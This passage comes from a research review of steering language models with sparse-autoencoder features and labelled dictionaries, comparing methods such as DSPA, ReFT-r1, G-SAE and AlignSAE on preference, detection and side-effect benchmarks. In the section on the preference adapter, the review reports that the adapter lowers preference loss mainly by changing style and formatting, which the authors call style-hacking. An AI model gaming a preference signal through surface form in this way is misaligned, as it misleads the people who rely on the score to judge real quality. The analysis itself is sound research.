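Each average is over the tokens of one answer. With their settings, β = 10 and γ = 5, the loss falls to 0.69 only when the preferred answer leads by 0.5 per token. A further penalty keeps v sparse.

The paper presents the adapter as a way to see what a model learns from preference training, not as an alternative to fine-tuning. The table compares the adapter with the unsteered model, with SimPO fine-tuning of all the weights, and with an adapter trained without access to features for style and formatting. GSM8K tests school mathematics. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

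| Model | Version | Preference loss | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Unsteered | 6.99 | 53.45 | 55.77 | 8.48 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.40 | 61.35 | not reported |
| Gemma-2-2B | Adapter | 2.58 | 7.05 | 56.10 | 0.98 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Adapter, no style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 60.13 | 2.93 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Unsteered | 6.09 | 75.73 | 61.02 | 34.71 |
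| Gemma-2-9B | Full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.78 | 59.4 | not reported |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adapter | 2.46 | 0.00 | 62.08 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Adapter, no style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 62.80 | 5.57 |

The adapter lowered the preference loss about as much as full fine-tuning did, but it badly damaged the model's output. When asked to list actors who started on Broadway, the steered 2B model left out the spaces between most words. MMLU scores rose, from 30 to 42 percent on the smaller model, but Bounhar and colleagues measured 57.58 percent for the same model without steering. The adapter may have mainly improved the format of the answers.

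To see what the adapter had learned, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the features by their descriptions into categories that included style (such as punctuation and lists) and alignment (such as honesty and safety). On the 2B model, switching off the adapter's changes to style features raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while switching off its changes to alignment features raised it only to 2.63. On the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes. They conclude that the adapter lowers the loss mainly by adjusting presentation, which they call style-hacking.

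This is good evidence about the trained adapter, even though the sorting agreed only moderately with a human's. It is weaker evidence about the preference data. When Ferrao and colleagues trained a new 9B adapter without any style features, it reached a loss of 2.62, almost as low as before, so the other features could lower the loss nearly as much. Full fine-tuning also left the 9B model's mathematical ability intact, while the adapter destroyed it, so the two must have learned somewhat different things. The adapter's use of style features may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary preference training.

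Changing fewer features didn't do less damage to math performance either. An earlier version of the 2B adapter, which used a different SAE and allowed negative activations, changed 360 features on an average token, compared with 95 for the later version. It reached almost the same loss, 2.60, but kept a higher GSM8K score, 44.05.

The adapter can be interpreted only in aggregate. The features that the 2B adapter amplified most include those for punctuation in code, dashes and the starts of paragraphs, which is consistent with the explanation based on style. The 9B adapter's top features are for French instructions and computer terms, followed by tokens that begin a text and medical statistics.

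Ferrao and colleagues compared the adapter with fixed vectors that were simple averages. On the 2B model, the best mean-difference vector reached a loss of 5.64 and the best average in feature space reached 5.39, compared with 2.58 for the adapter. The researchers did not train a dense adapter of similar size, which could also have changed its output from token to token. The adapter's advantage therefore reflects its training and its dependence on the input, and may have nothing to do with the dictionary.

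### Depending on the prompt without training a policy

DSPA (Dynamic SAE Steering for Preference Alignment), by Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *DSPA*, also adapts to the input but uses no gradient descent to build the intervention. It uses one SAE at an early layer to describe the prompt and another, usually at a late layer, to change the response. From UltraFeedback's answer pairs, Wedgwood and colleagues compute a table of averages:

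A_ij = average of g_i(x) [ρ_j(y₊) − ρ_j(y₋)]

The gate g_i is 1 if feature i is unusually frequent in the prompt and 0 otherwise. The share ρ_j is the fraction of an answer's tokens on which response feature j is active. An entry is negative if the response feature is more common in rejected answers to prompts of that kind.

For a new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 most frequent prompt features, adds up their rows of the table, and selects the 16 response features with the lowest totals. At each token the model writes, DSPA lowers whichever of these features are active by a fifth of the token's strongest activation, stopping at zero. Suppose the table links coding questions to filler phrases in rejected answers, and the strongest activation on a token is 50. A filler feature at 14 drops to 4, one at 6 drops to 0, and one at 0 stays there.

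Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned all their models to follow instructions, then scored them on MT-Bench, where GPT-4o rates conversations out of 10, and on AlpacaEval, with a different judge from the one Ferrao and colleagues used. DPO, a standard method, fine-tunes the weights on preference pairs. The dense direction and the fixed set of features come from the same pairs, but neither depends on the prompt.

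| Method | MT-Bench: Gemma-2-2B | MT-Bench: Gemma-2-9B | MT-Bench: Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval: Gemma-2-2B | AlpacaEval: Gemma-2-9B | AlpacaEval: Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 3.91 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 17.54 | 21.12 | 13.47 |
| Prompting | 3.84 | 4.60 | 3.88 | 15.28 | 22.51 | 11.74 |
| Fixed set of features | 3.49 | 4.33 | 3.24 | 9.33 | 13.56 | 8.58 |
| Dense direction | 4.32 | 4.36 | 4.48 | 16.94 | 18.88 | 12.95 |
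| DSPA | 4.39 | 5.02 | 4.86 | 19.30 | 20.00 | 17.83 |
| DPO | 4.36 | 5.05 | 5.52 | 15.82 | 17.39 | 24.60 |

DSPA improves on the unsteered model in five of the six columns and hardly changes scores on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU. Unlike Ferrao and colleagues' adapter, it can only weaken features that are already active, which limits how much it can change the model's behavior. DSPA needs little data. With 250 preference pairs instead of about 61,000, its MT-Bench scores fell to 3.95, 4.82 and 4.69 but stayed above those of the unsteered models.

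The features it suppresses most are fairly easy to interpret and include filler phrases, polite openings and first-person statements of opinion. Among the 50 features with the lowest totals over all prompts, gpt-5-mini classified 34 as managing the conversation and 5 as carrying content, compared with 15 and 18 among 50 random features. Only one of the 50 lowest concerned text structure, such as lists. Ferrao and colleagues found that formatting accounted for most of the effect on the same kind of data. Both methods therefore indicate that the preferences they pick up are largely about form, but they differ on which aspects of form. Wedgwood and colleagues did not have people check the feature descriptions.

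Among the interventions in the table that ignore the prompt, the dense direction beats the fixed set of dictionary features in all six columns, often by a wide margin, which is evidence against the dictionary. DSPA beats the dense direction only when its choice of features depends on the prompt and its edits depend on the token. A dense method could also vary with the prompt, for example by keeping a separate mean-difference vector for each kind of question, but Wedgwood and colleagues did not test one.

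## Does it help to train the dictionary itself with labels?

Nearly all the methods so far leave the dictionary unchanged. If it has no good feature for a concept, selecting features with labels can't find one, and a vector trained in the dictionary's coordinates has to be a combination of other features. Other methods therefore use the labels to train the dictionary itself.

### What unlabelled training can miss

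An SAE's loss rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, and a dictionary can do well at this without giving each concept its own feature. It may instead spread one concept over several features, which is called feature splitting. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Guiding Monosemanticity*, measured this on Llama-3-8B for toxicity, Shakespearean style and 24 kinds of personal information. The best single feature of an ordinary SAE detected a concept with an average accuracy of 70 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A decision tree needed 41 of the ordinary SAE's features to match the 86 percent accuracy of one feature trained with labels. For usernames and phone numbers, it needed more than 750. Some of these features may only help to rule out other topics, so the counts probably overstate how many features each concept is split into.

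The loss can also cause a feature to stay off where it should be active, which researchers call absorption. Suppose the activation for a text about baseball is s + b, where all texts about sport share the direction s and only baseball texts contain b. Separate features for sport and baseball would both have to be active, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the baseball feature has the direction s + b instead, it can reconstruct the activation equally well by itself, and the penalty is only λ as long as the sport feature is off. Training therefore favors this solution, and the sport feature misses every text about baseball. This explanation is derived from the loss rather than measured. The 70 percent accuracy above is consistent with it, but that figure includes false alarms as well as misses.

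Rare concepts may have no feature at all, since a feature that seldom fires does little to lower the loss. The nearest evidence comes from a vision model. In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 65,536 features on ImageNet photographs and matched each feature to the closest concept in a list. On two lists of concepts related to ImageNet, 27 and 45 percent of the concepts had no feature, compared with 4 percent on a list of 1,197 simpler visual concepts. Each feature was matched to only one concept, so some of the missing concepts may be near-synonyms of others on the list. Kulkarni and colleagues also didn't sort the concepts by frequency, so it is unclear how many of the missing ones were rare.

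Härle and colleagues cite work by Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs tend to learn different features in different training runs, even with the same data, architecture and layer. A feature that steers well in one dictionary may therefore have no counterpart in another dictionary for the same model.

### One direction for each named concept

The most direct remedy is to start from a list of concepts and learn a direction for each. ReFT-r1, the method that came closest to fine-tuning among the steering vectors in AxBench, does this with a single vector w of length 1 that serves for both detection and steering. For each token i, it computes how strongly the concept is present:

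a_i = ReLU(h_i · w)

During training, it then adds w to every token of the text, at a strength m equal to the average of the k largest values of a_i:

h′_i = h_i + m w

Wu and colleagues train w to minimize

L = −Σ log p(y_t) + λ Σ a_i

The first sum runs over the tokens of the training answer and rewards a vector that makes this answer more likely. The second runs over the tokens outside the top k and penalizes a vector that responds to them.

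For example, suppose k = 2 and a text has five tokens. One candidate direction gives activations of 9, 7, 1, 0 and 0. The intervention then adds 8w at every token, and the penalty is λ. Another candidate gives an activation of 8 on every token. It also adds 8w, but its penalty is 24λ, so its total loss is higher unless it makes the answer much more likely. A direction that isn't active anywhere in the text gets a strength of zero, so it can't help with the answer. The loss therefore pushes w toward a direction that is present in the text and helps to produce it.

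This could explain why ReFT-r1 scored 0.543 on steering, while the plain supervised vector scored 0.026. The plain vector also makes the training answers more likely, but it only adds w to each activation, and its loss has no term for detection. Wu and colleagues suggest that learning detection and steering jointly may be the key. They didn't test this by removing one part at a time, and some of their other results suggest that other factors matter too.

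The plain vector detected concepts fairly well, with an average AUROC of 0.912, close to ReFT-r1's 0.938, so it had learned something about them. Training on answers alone can evidently work for steering. LoReFT, which trains a somewhat richer edit to the activations, also has no detection term, yet it scored 0.741 on steering. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* later obtained a high score from a learned shift of the activations under a different protocol.

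Another possible cause is the vector's length. Wu and colleagues fixed the length of every other steering vector at 1, but let this one's length vary because it hardly steered the model at that length. At test time, they set the steering strength α to a chosen factor times the vector's largest activation on the detection data. Tripling the length of the vector w also triples its activations, and therefore α, so αw becomes nine times as long. If they applied this rule unchanged to the plain vector, their fourteen factors could easily have missed the range in which it works. ReFT-r1 avoids this problem because its vector has a fixed length and is trained at strengths taken from its own activations.

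Wu and colleagues also released training data for all of the roughly 16,000 concepts in a Gemma Scope concept list, together with dictionaries of ReFT-r1 and mean-difference vectors trained on that data. The texts would cost under 70 dollars in total, assuming 72 positive examples per concept, as in the benchmark, at less than 0.006 cents each.

The result looks like an SAE's dictionary, with thousands of named directions that can each be used to detect a concept and steer the model. But Wu and colleagues train each direction separately and don't require the directions to add up to an activation. A new concept can therefore be added without retraining the rest. The dictionary is limited to concepts that someone thought to name, and the names for these 16,000 came from an SAE.

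### Tying some features to labels

A less drastic approach is to train an ordinary SAE but reserve a few features for named concepts. Härle, Friedrich and colleagues (2024), in *SCAR*, did this with one labelled feature. Their later method, G-SAE, handles several. It squeezes feature activations into the range from 0 to 1 and trains the SAE with

L = ‖h − ĥ‖² / ‖h‖² − (1/n) Σ [y_i log z_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − z_i)]

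The first term is the reconstruction error relative to the size of the activation. The second compares each of the n labelled features with its label y_i, which is normally 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not. For a token with label 1, the penalty is 0.11 if the feature's activation is 0.9 and 2.3 if it is 0.1. The rest of the 24,576 features are trained only on reconstruction, as in any SAE.

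The labelled features detect their concepts much better than the best features of an ordinary SAE. But Härle and colleagues also measured how far accuracy drops when one removes the best feature, and from this one can work out how well the next-best feature does:

| Concept | Ordinary SAE: best feature | Ordinary SAE: next best | G-SAE: labelled feature | G-SAE: next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
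| Shakespearean style | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Personal information | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Without its labelled feature, G-SAE still has a feature that detects the concept slightly better than anything in the ordinary SAE. The labels have therefore added a good detector to the dictionary without confining the concept to that one feature, because no term in the loss discourages the unlabelled features from representing it too. Toxicity gained least, perhaps because it covers several things, such as insults and profanity.

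The improvement in steering is smaller. Härle and colleagues score each continuation by averaging a classifier's score for the target and a language model's score for grammar and coherence:

| Task | Unsteered | Mean difference | Ordinary SAE | G-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less toxicity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| More Shakespearean style | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Both at once | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
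| Less personal information | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

G-SAE scores at least as high as every other method on all four tasks, and 0.02 to 0.08 higher than the ordinary SAE. These scores are hard to interpret because they are arithmetic means. Fluent text that completely ignores the target can score 0.5, whereas AxBench's harmonic mean would give it zero. The ordinary SAE was also at a disadvantage because its features had to be identified after training, and a feature that detects a concept well may steer badly.

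G-SAE can adjust its steering strength to how much of the concept is already present, but Härle and colleagues switch this adjustment off when steering a single concept. The adjustment therefore can't explain G-SAE's success on the toxicity task as they describe it, although they attribute the success to it.

One can also add the labels to an SAE that is already trained. In a separate comparison, this isolated the concepts better than using the labels from the start, but it made the reconstructions worse. The comparison scored how well the model still predicts text from the reconstructions, where a perfect reconstruction would score 1. With the labels for personal information, the score was 0.897 when they were added later and 0.991 when they were used from the start. For toxicity and style, the drop was only about 0.015.

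### Keeping the concept out of the other features

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AlignSAE*, add the term that G-SAE lacks. They first train an SAE without labels, then continue with a loss that has three additions:

- a classification term that rewards the labelled feature for the correct concept for being more active than the other labelled features
- a decorrelation term that penalizes correlation between the labelled features and the rest
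- an answer term that rewards the labelled features for containing enough information to predict the correct answer

They fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The labelled features stand for six relations, such as birth date, employer and university, and 10,000 other features have no labels. To test steering, they ask the model for one fact and add the decoder direction for another. For example, if they ask for a person's birth date and add the university direction, the model should name that person's university.

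At the best layer, this worked 54 percent of the time at strength 1, 85 percent at strength 2, and 23 percent at strength 10. The abstract reports 94.8 percent, but the published error counts show 154 failures in about 1,000 trials, which matches the 85 percent figure. In about three quarters of the failures at strength 2, the model gave a wrong answer of the right kind, such as another university.

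The most informative result comes from leaving out one term at a time. The table shows how often the most active labelled feature is the right one, for questions worded in new ways, and how often steering gives the right answer at the best strength for each version:

| Training loss | Right feature | Steering success | Best strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| All terms | 0.912 | 0.847 | 2 |
| No classification term | 0.167 | 0.053 | 0.1 |
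| No decorrelation term | 0.689 | 0.046 | 10 |
| No answer term | 0.172 | 0.720 | 100 |

With six relations, guessing would pick the right feature 17 percent of the time. Without the decorrelation term, the features still detect the relations fairly well, but steering with them fails almost completely. This is probably because the free features already represent the relations. The decoder can then rebuild the activation without the labelled features, so their decoder directions contribute little to the reconstruction. G-SAE has no decorrelation term either, which might be why its large gain in detection brought only a small gain in steering. Härle and colleagues suggest adding one in future work.

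Leaving out the answer term has the opposite effect. The features detect the relations no better than chance, but steering with them succeeds 72 percent of the time, at a strength fifty times higher. Good detection and good steering therefore don't always occur together, even when both halves of the feature train on the same labels.

Yang and colleagues compared AlignSAE with an ordinary SAE on two-step questions, such as "Who is the classmate of the mentor of Barbara?", using 20 relations. AlignSAE steered successfully about four times as often as the ordinary SAE, and it also beat steering with a linear probe's direction. The abstract also reports that AlignSAE separates concepts 9 to infinitely many times better than the ordinary SAE. The upper figure is infinite because the ordinary SAE scored exactly zero on that measure for the six relations. All these results come from a small model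 that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on template questions with a fixed set of relations. They may not carry over to concepts such as toxicity and sycophancy, which have much less definite boundaries than a birth date.

Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, use a different method to separate the concept from everything else. They give the label directly to the decoder and train the encoder's output to be statistically independent of that label. They can then steer by decoding with a different label. Their autoencoder isn't sparse, so it doesn't provide a dictionary of other features.

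### Labelled features in vision models

Two further methods come from image models, where programs can supply the labels. Kulkarni and colleagues' method, CB-SAE, scores every feature of a trained SAE for interpretability and steerability, deletes the worst, and keeps about 30,000 of the original 65,536. It then adds labelled features for concepts on the user's list that the remaining features don't cover. Three objectives train these new features while the old ones stay fixed:

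- They should restore the reconstruction accuracy that was lost through the deletions.
- Their activations should match how strongly CLIP, a model that relates images to text, associates the image with each concept.
- When the encoder reads the reconstruction, it should find the same concepts again.

The third objective is meant to help with steering. It ensures the decoder represents a concept in a form the encoder can detect, but it doesn't test how a later model uses that representation. In an ablation, including this objective raised steerability by 2.9 percent.

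To measure steerability, Kulkarni and colleagues activate one feature in the image encoder of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. They show it a blank white image, ask for a one-word description, and compare the word with the feature's concept. They also try this with all other features set to zero. A score of 1 means a perfect match:

| Set of features | Interpretability | Steerability, other features at zero | Steerability, white image |
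|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Deleted features | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Kept features | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New labelled features | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Complete CB-SAE | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

The steering improvement comes from deleting features. The kept features average 0.263, and adding the labelled ones lowers this slightly. Deleting the lowest-scoring features also necessarily raises the average of those same scores, as filtering did in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Still, the labelled features average 0.231, which is better than the original average, and they cover concepts that the remaining SAE features don't. They are a real gain for someone who needs one of those concepts.

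Kulkarni and colleagues report that steerability improved by an average of 14.5 percent across three models. They give a gain of 14.0 percent for one of them, a LLaVA variant with a different image encoder, but the gain calculated from its published scores is about 7 percent, which would lower the average to about 12 percent. The gain on an image generator was only 2 percent.

*Concept-SAE* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses more detailed labels. A vision-language model decides whether a concept such as a beard appears in an image, and a segmentation model marks where. The labelled part of the autoencoder learns to predict both. Ding and colleagues then freeze that part and train the free features to reconstruct what it missed. This order should make the free features less likely to duplicate the labelled concepts, which have already contributed what they can to the reconstruction.

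The location labels seem to help. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt an image model's activations from facial concepts alone, the error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large in the background as in the face. With an older method trained only on whether each concept is present, the two errors were about equal. They report no numerical comparison with an ordinary SAE.

Ding and colleagues also steered a classifier by editing concept scores. When it mistook a man for a woman, they raised the scores for "beard" and "adam's apple", which often corrected the mistake. This shows that the scores affect the output, but the method can't correct errors in practice because one has to know the right answer to decide which way to move the scores.

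### Pairs of texts instead of labels

Labels may not be necessary if the training texts come in suitable pairs. Joshi and colleagues introduce sparse shift autoencoders, which learn from the differences between paired texts. They prove that, under certain conditions, the learned features must be the true concepts, a property called identifiability. The proof does not fix the features' order or scale, because the data cannot determine either.

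The method minimizes the reconstruction error of the differences while keeping the average number of active features at or below a limit. A small example shows why the limit matters. Suppose texts in a pair can differ in language, with direction a, or in gender, with direction b. A dictionary with the directions a + b and a − b can rebuild every difference perfectly. But a pair that differs only in language, by 2a, would then need both features:

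2a = (a + b) + (a − b)

For a pair that differs in only one concept, the correct dictionary needs one feature and the wrong dictionary needs more, so the wrong one exceeds the feature limit if there are enough such pairs. If language and gender always changed together, both dictionaries would need two features for every pair, and the method could not distinguish them.

The proof requires four assumptions:

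1. The model represents concepts linearly, so an activation is a weighted sum of concept directions.
2. No direction of a concept that varies within pairs is a combination of the other such directions.
3. The differences are varied enough to cover all combinations of these concepts.
4. For each concept, there are pairs in which it stays fixed, and together these pairs include changes in all the other concepts. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously.

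The limit must also equal the true average number of changes, and the dictionary must have exactly as many features as there are varying concepts.

The second assumption is demanding because it allows at most as many varying concepts as the activation has dimensions (2,304 in Gemma-2-2B). Joshi and colleagues say that any two prompts from a dataset can form a pair. This may be fine for a narrow dataset, but two random texts from the web could differ in almost anything, and SAEs are motivated by the idea that models have far more concepts than dimensions. For such varied text, the guarantee requires pairs that hold most concepts fixed. Choosing those pairs is a weak form of supervision, even if nobody names the concepts.

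The experiments don't quite meet the conditions either. Joshi and colleagues didn't know the number of concepts in real text, so they used as many features as the activation has dimensions. They found that using more features than the true number of concepts made the features match known concepts substantially less well but made steering more accurate. They also replaced the count of active features with the total size of their activations, which is easier to optimize.

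The table shows how well the learned features correlate with labelled concepts on four real datasets, using Gemma-2-2B. For newly trained SAEs, it gives the score of the best of three ordinary designs on each dataset.

| Dataset | Sparse shift autoencoder | Gemma Scope SAE | Best newly trained SAE | Linear probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
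| Refusal | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.90 |
| Biographies | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The new method scores higher than the unsupervised ones on every dataset, but only slightly higher on two. On the biographies its score has a spread of 0.21, presumably between training runs, which is large for a method meant to recover the same concepts every time. The labelled probe scores highest on all four datasets, by a wide margin on sycophancy and refusal.

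For steering, most of the evidence compares steered activations with the activations of the target text. The only test on generated text used the biographies and counted male and female pronouns. The new method's vector produced mostly female pronouns at a lower strength than the Gemma Scope feature. The vector acted at the last layer, just before the model picks a word, which is probably an easy place to change a pronoun. Joshi and colleagues also used the gender labels to find the right feature, so the test depended on labels. They don't claim that their method is generally better than an SAE.

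### What comes in with the labels

A labelled dictionary is only as broad as its list of concepts. Härle and colleagues note that supervising many concepts quickly becomes impractical, and suggest generating some of the labels automatically. If an SAE already represents a concept well, it may be enough to attach the label after training, as Jørgensen and Hansen do with forum tags. Labelling after training leaves the rest of the dictionary unchanged, including features that nobody would have thought to list. But it can't add a concept that the SAE has missed, so training with labels is most clearly useful for those concepts.

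A direction trained with labels can also learn something other than the concept. AxBench includes a detector that only counts words and uses nothing from inside the language model. Its average AUROC was 0.914, compared with 0.938 for ReFT-r1 and 0.942 for the mean difference. Wu and colleagues explain that it exploits statistical biases in text written by language models. A direction trained on the same texts could learn these biases along with the concept. A vector that had learned only the biases would get a low steering score, because it would fail the judge's test for the concept. But a vector that added both the concept and some of gpt-4o-mini's style would lose no points as long as the answer stayed relevant and fluent.

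Coarse labels create similar problems. Unless more precise labels exist, G-SAE labels every token in a toxic text "toxic", including the harmless words. Härle and colleagues expect these errors to average out over many texts. They should for words like "the", which are about equally common in toxic and harmless texts, but not for the name of a group that people often insult. A feature trained this way could learn to treat the name itself as a sign of toxicity. In vision models, the labelling programs' mistakes get into the dictionary in the same way. Ding and colleagues warn that noisy labels could impose meanings that the model doesn't have.

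In one of Joshi and colleagues' experiments, labels did worse than pairs. On a constructed dataset with two correlated concepts, the probe trained on labels scored 0.77 and the sparse shift autoencoder, trained on pairs, scored 0.90. If two concepts usually occur together, a probe for one can reduce its error by also responding to the other. Pairs in which only one concept changes make it possible to separate the two. Someone collecting labels could get much the same benefit by including texts in which one concept appears without the other.

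A labelled feature can detect and steer a concept well without showing how the model organizes it. Yang and colleagues point out that the one-to-one match between features and relations in AlignSAE comes from their training objective and doesn't necessarily reflect the model's own structure. The activation must contain the information for a feature to detect it, but the model may store that information in several places.

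## Do hybrid methods change only what they are meant to change?

A steering vector can make a model write about weddings and also make it worse at arithmetic, or more inclined to agree with the user. When researchers call a hybrid method more precise, they may mean that it has a stronger effect on the target, that it does less damage to fluency and ability, or that it causes fewer unrelated changes in behavior. These are separate claims, and each needs its own measurement:

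- **Effect on the target:** how often the target behavior appears, on prompts that nobody used to build or tune the vector.
- **Damage:** tests of fluency, and of skills unrelated to the target, with the steering switched on.
- **Unrelated changes:** a list of other behaviors, fixed in advance and measured with and without steering.

A vector can do well on the first two and badly on the third. For example, a corrigibility vector that just makes the model say yes could pass both kinds of test and still make the model more sycophantic. Some side effects belong to the target, since text about weddings naturally mentions marriage. A prompt asking for the same behavior is a useful comparison, because a change that only the vector causes is probably not part of the target.

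The AxBench score and the behavior-coherence score both combine the first claim with part of the second. Neither covers the third.

### FGAA's tests of general ability

Soo and colleagues tested ability separately. They steered Gemma-2-2B at layer 12 with FGAA, SAE-TS, the mean difference and a single decoder direction, with every vector scaled to length 1. They ran three tests:

- Perplexity, which measures how badly the model predicts a text, on 100 samples of web text. They averaged over the vectors for all nine topics, at strengths up to 300.
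- MMLU, using the first five questions from each of its 57 subjects, or 285 in all.
- MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten answer options, using the first ten questions from each of its 14 categories, or 140 in all.

To save computation, they ran the two question tests with only three topics (anger, Christian evangelism and conspiracies), at strengths up to 200.

Perplexity stayed close to normal up to a strength of about 40 for every method except the single decoder direction, which raised it at lower strengths. Above 40, it rose for all four methods. Scores on both question tests fell sharply between strengths of 50 and 150 and ended near zero. Guessing would give 25 percent on MMLU, so the model had presumably stopped giving valid answers at the highest strengths.

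These results don't show that FGAA protects the model's abilities better than a mean-difference vector does, and Soo and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is similar for every method. At low strengths, MMLU-Pro scores rose slightly with the other three methods but stayed flat with FGAA, which they take to mean that FGAA's interventions are "more precisely targeted". But the test had 140 questions, so each was worth 0.7 points, and a slight rise could easily be chance.

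Like SAE-TS when steering toward London, FGAA sometimes scored best at steering strengths where the model's ability was already falling. Its best strength for love on this model was 80. Its best strength for conspiracies on Gemma-2-9B was 120, but the ability tests did not include that model.

### Equal strength or equal effect?

Comparing methods at the same strength can also be misleading. Two vectors of length 1 push the activation equally far, but one may need a much smaller push to produce the behavior. Here are invented results for two vectors:

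| Strength | Vector A: target rate | Vector A: MMLU | Vector B: target rate | Vector B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 57% | 10% | 57% |
| 40 | 60% | 55% | 30% | 57% |
| 80 | 90% | 40% | 60% | 50% |

It is better to compare the damage from each method at strengths that give the same effect on the target than at equal strengths, because a vector that did nothing would look safest at any strength. At a strength of 40, B looks safer than A because it leaves MMLU unchanged. When both are set to produce the behavior 60 percent of the time, A lowers MMLU by two points and B lowers it by seven.

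Perplexity on ordinary text is also a flawed measure of side effects, because part of the rise is an intended effect of steering. A model steered toward weddings assigns more probability to words about weddings, so it will predict a text about tax law worse even if its own writing is flawless.

One can also compare the methods' effects at a fixed level of quality. Morise did this for DESSIRT, SDCV and prompting, counting only settings whose average score for fluency and correct question form was at least 4.9 out of 5 on Gemma, or 4.5 on Llama. This is fairer than comparing methods at equal strength, but a model could meet the threshold and still have lost factual knowledge.

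### Same direction, different tokens

The damage also depends on which tokens receive the vector. Eshraghi and colleagues kept the direction and strength fixed and varied only this choice. Each of their methods may steer a set share of the tokens. The simpler one, CFP, steers a token when

h · u ≤ τ

where u is the steering direction, pointing toward the desired behavior, and τ is a threshold that produces the chosen share. It therefore skips tokens whose activations already point the right way. The other, CLABS, steers each token with probability

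p = p₀ + κ₁e + κ₂ē

limited to the range from 0 to 1. Here e is how far the current token falls short of a set level of alignment with u, and ē is a running average of this shortfall over roughly the last five tokens. With their settings, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 0.2, a shortfall of 0.3 raises the probability by 0.36 if the running average is also 0.3. If the model has recently been 0.3 above the level, it raises the probability by only 0.24.

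The table shows the results of steering Gemma-2-2B toward fear while it answered ordinary instructions. Perplexity is measured on the model's own answers. The win rates show how often each judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one, so 50 means no preference.

| Setting | Perplexity | Win rate, GPT-5-mini | Win rate, Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.0 | – | – |
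| Prompting | 24.1 | 50.3 | 48.1 |
| Every token | 48.6 | 38.4 | 39.6 |
| Half the tokens, at random | 33.1 | 40.7 | 44.7 |
| Half the tokens, CFP | 27.1 | 46.9 | 46.8 |
| Half the tokens, CLABS | 25.4 | 44.6 | 46.2 |

In separate tests on neutral text, CLABS at about this budget kept 89 to 92 percent of the emotional shift produced by steering every token. The effects were close to equal, but perplexity rose by 2.4 with CLABS and by 25.6 with steering every token. A study that applied a sparse vector to some tokens and a dense one to all of them could therefore find a large difference caused by the choice of tokens rather than the dictionary.

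Eshraghi and colleagues expected their direction, a sum of ten SAE features, to be "less entangled with unrelated attributes" than a mean-difference vector. They didn't test this, because every method in their experiments used the same direction. The test would be easy to add because neither gate needs the SAE while the model runs, so a mean-difference vector could replace the sparse one without other changes.

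### Comparisons by outside researchers

Most comparisons of sparse and dense steering come from people proposing a sparse method. Xie (2025) set out to compare the two in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, but also proposed a new way to choose the sparse feature and a schedule that weakens steering as the answer gets longer. Xie listed the features most active at the end of prompts that contained an instruction or worked examples, then removed any that were also among the most active when the instruction or examples were left out. Xie computed the mean-difference vector from the same pairs of prompts.

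Neither kind of vector was consistently better on formatting instructions. The instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B wrote valid JSON in 97.6 percent of cases with the mean difference and 43.9 percent with the best feature. For lowercase text, the mean difference scored 95.6 percent and the better feature 92.2 percent. For uppercase, the feature scored 81.6 percent and the mean difference 65.5 percent. The two were about equal at getting answers in ten languages. For including or excluding a given word, Xie found no feature that distinguished the two sets of prompts. The percentages imply 82 to 90 prompts per format, so the two lowercase scores differ by three answers.

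The mathematics results favor the feature, but they also suggest a simpler explanation. The table gives the percentage of problems for which the correct number appeared somewhere in the answer. For each vector, Xie also tested a matching word, added to the prompt by hand without any steering. For the mean difference, this was the word the steered model tended to start with, "If" on the 2B model and "First" on the 9B model. For the features, the words were "Since" and "to".

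| Model and test | Unsteered | Mean difference | Its word | SAE feature | Its word | Eight worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 13.0 | 16.4 | 18.9 | 18.4 | 27.3 |
| 2B, ASDiv | 49.2 | 50.3 | 47.6 | 56.0 | 56.3 | 60.9 |
| 2B, MAWPS | 56.4 | 58.2 | 58.5 | 69.5 | 69.7 | 79.7 |
| 2B, SVAMP | 39.7 | 42.2 | 42.3 | 43.5 | 44.2 | 48.5 |
| 9B, GSM8K | 22.4 | 58.7 | 58.2 | 52.2 | 51.6 | 69.7 |
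| 9B, ASDiv | 73.1 | 74.7 | 73.6 | 76.9 | 76.8 | 82.7 |
| 9B, MAWPS | 80.8 | 82.9 | 83.3 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 95.3 |
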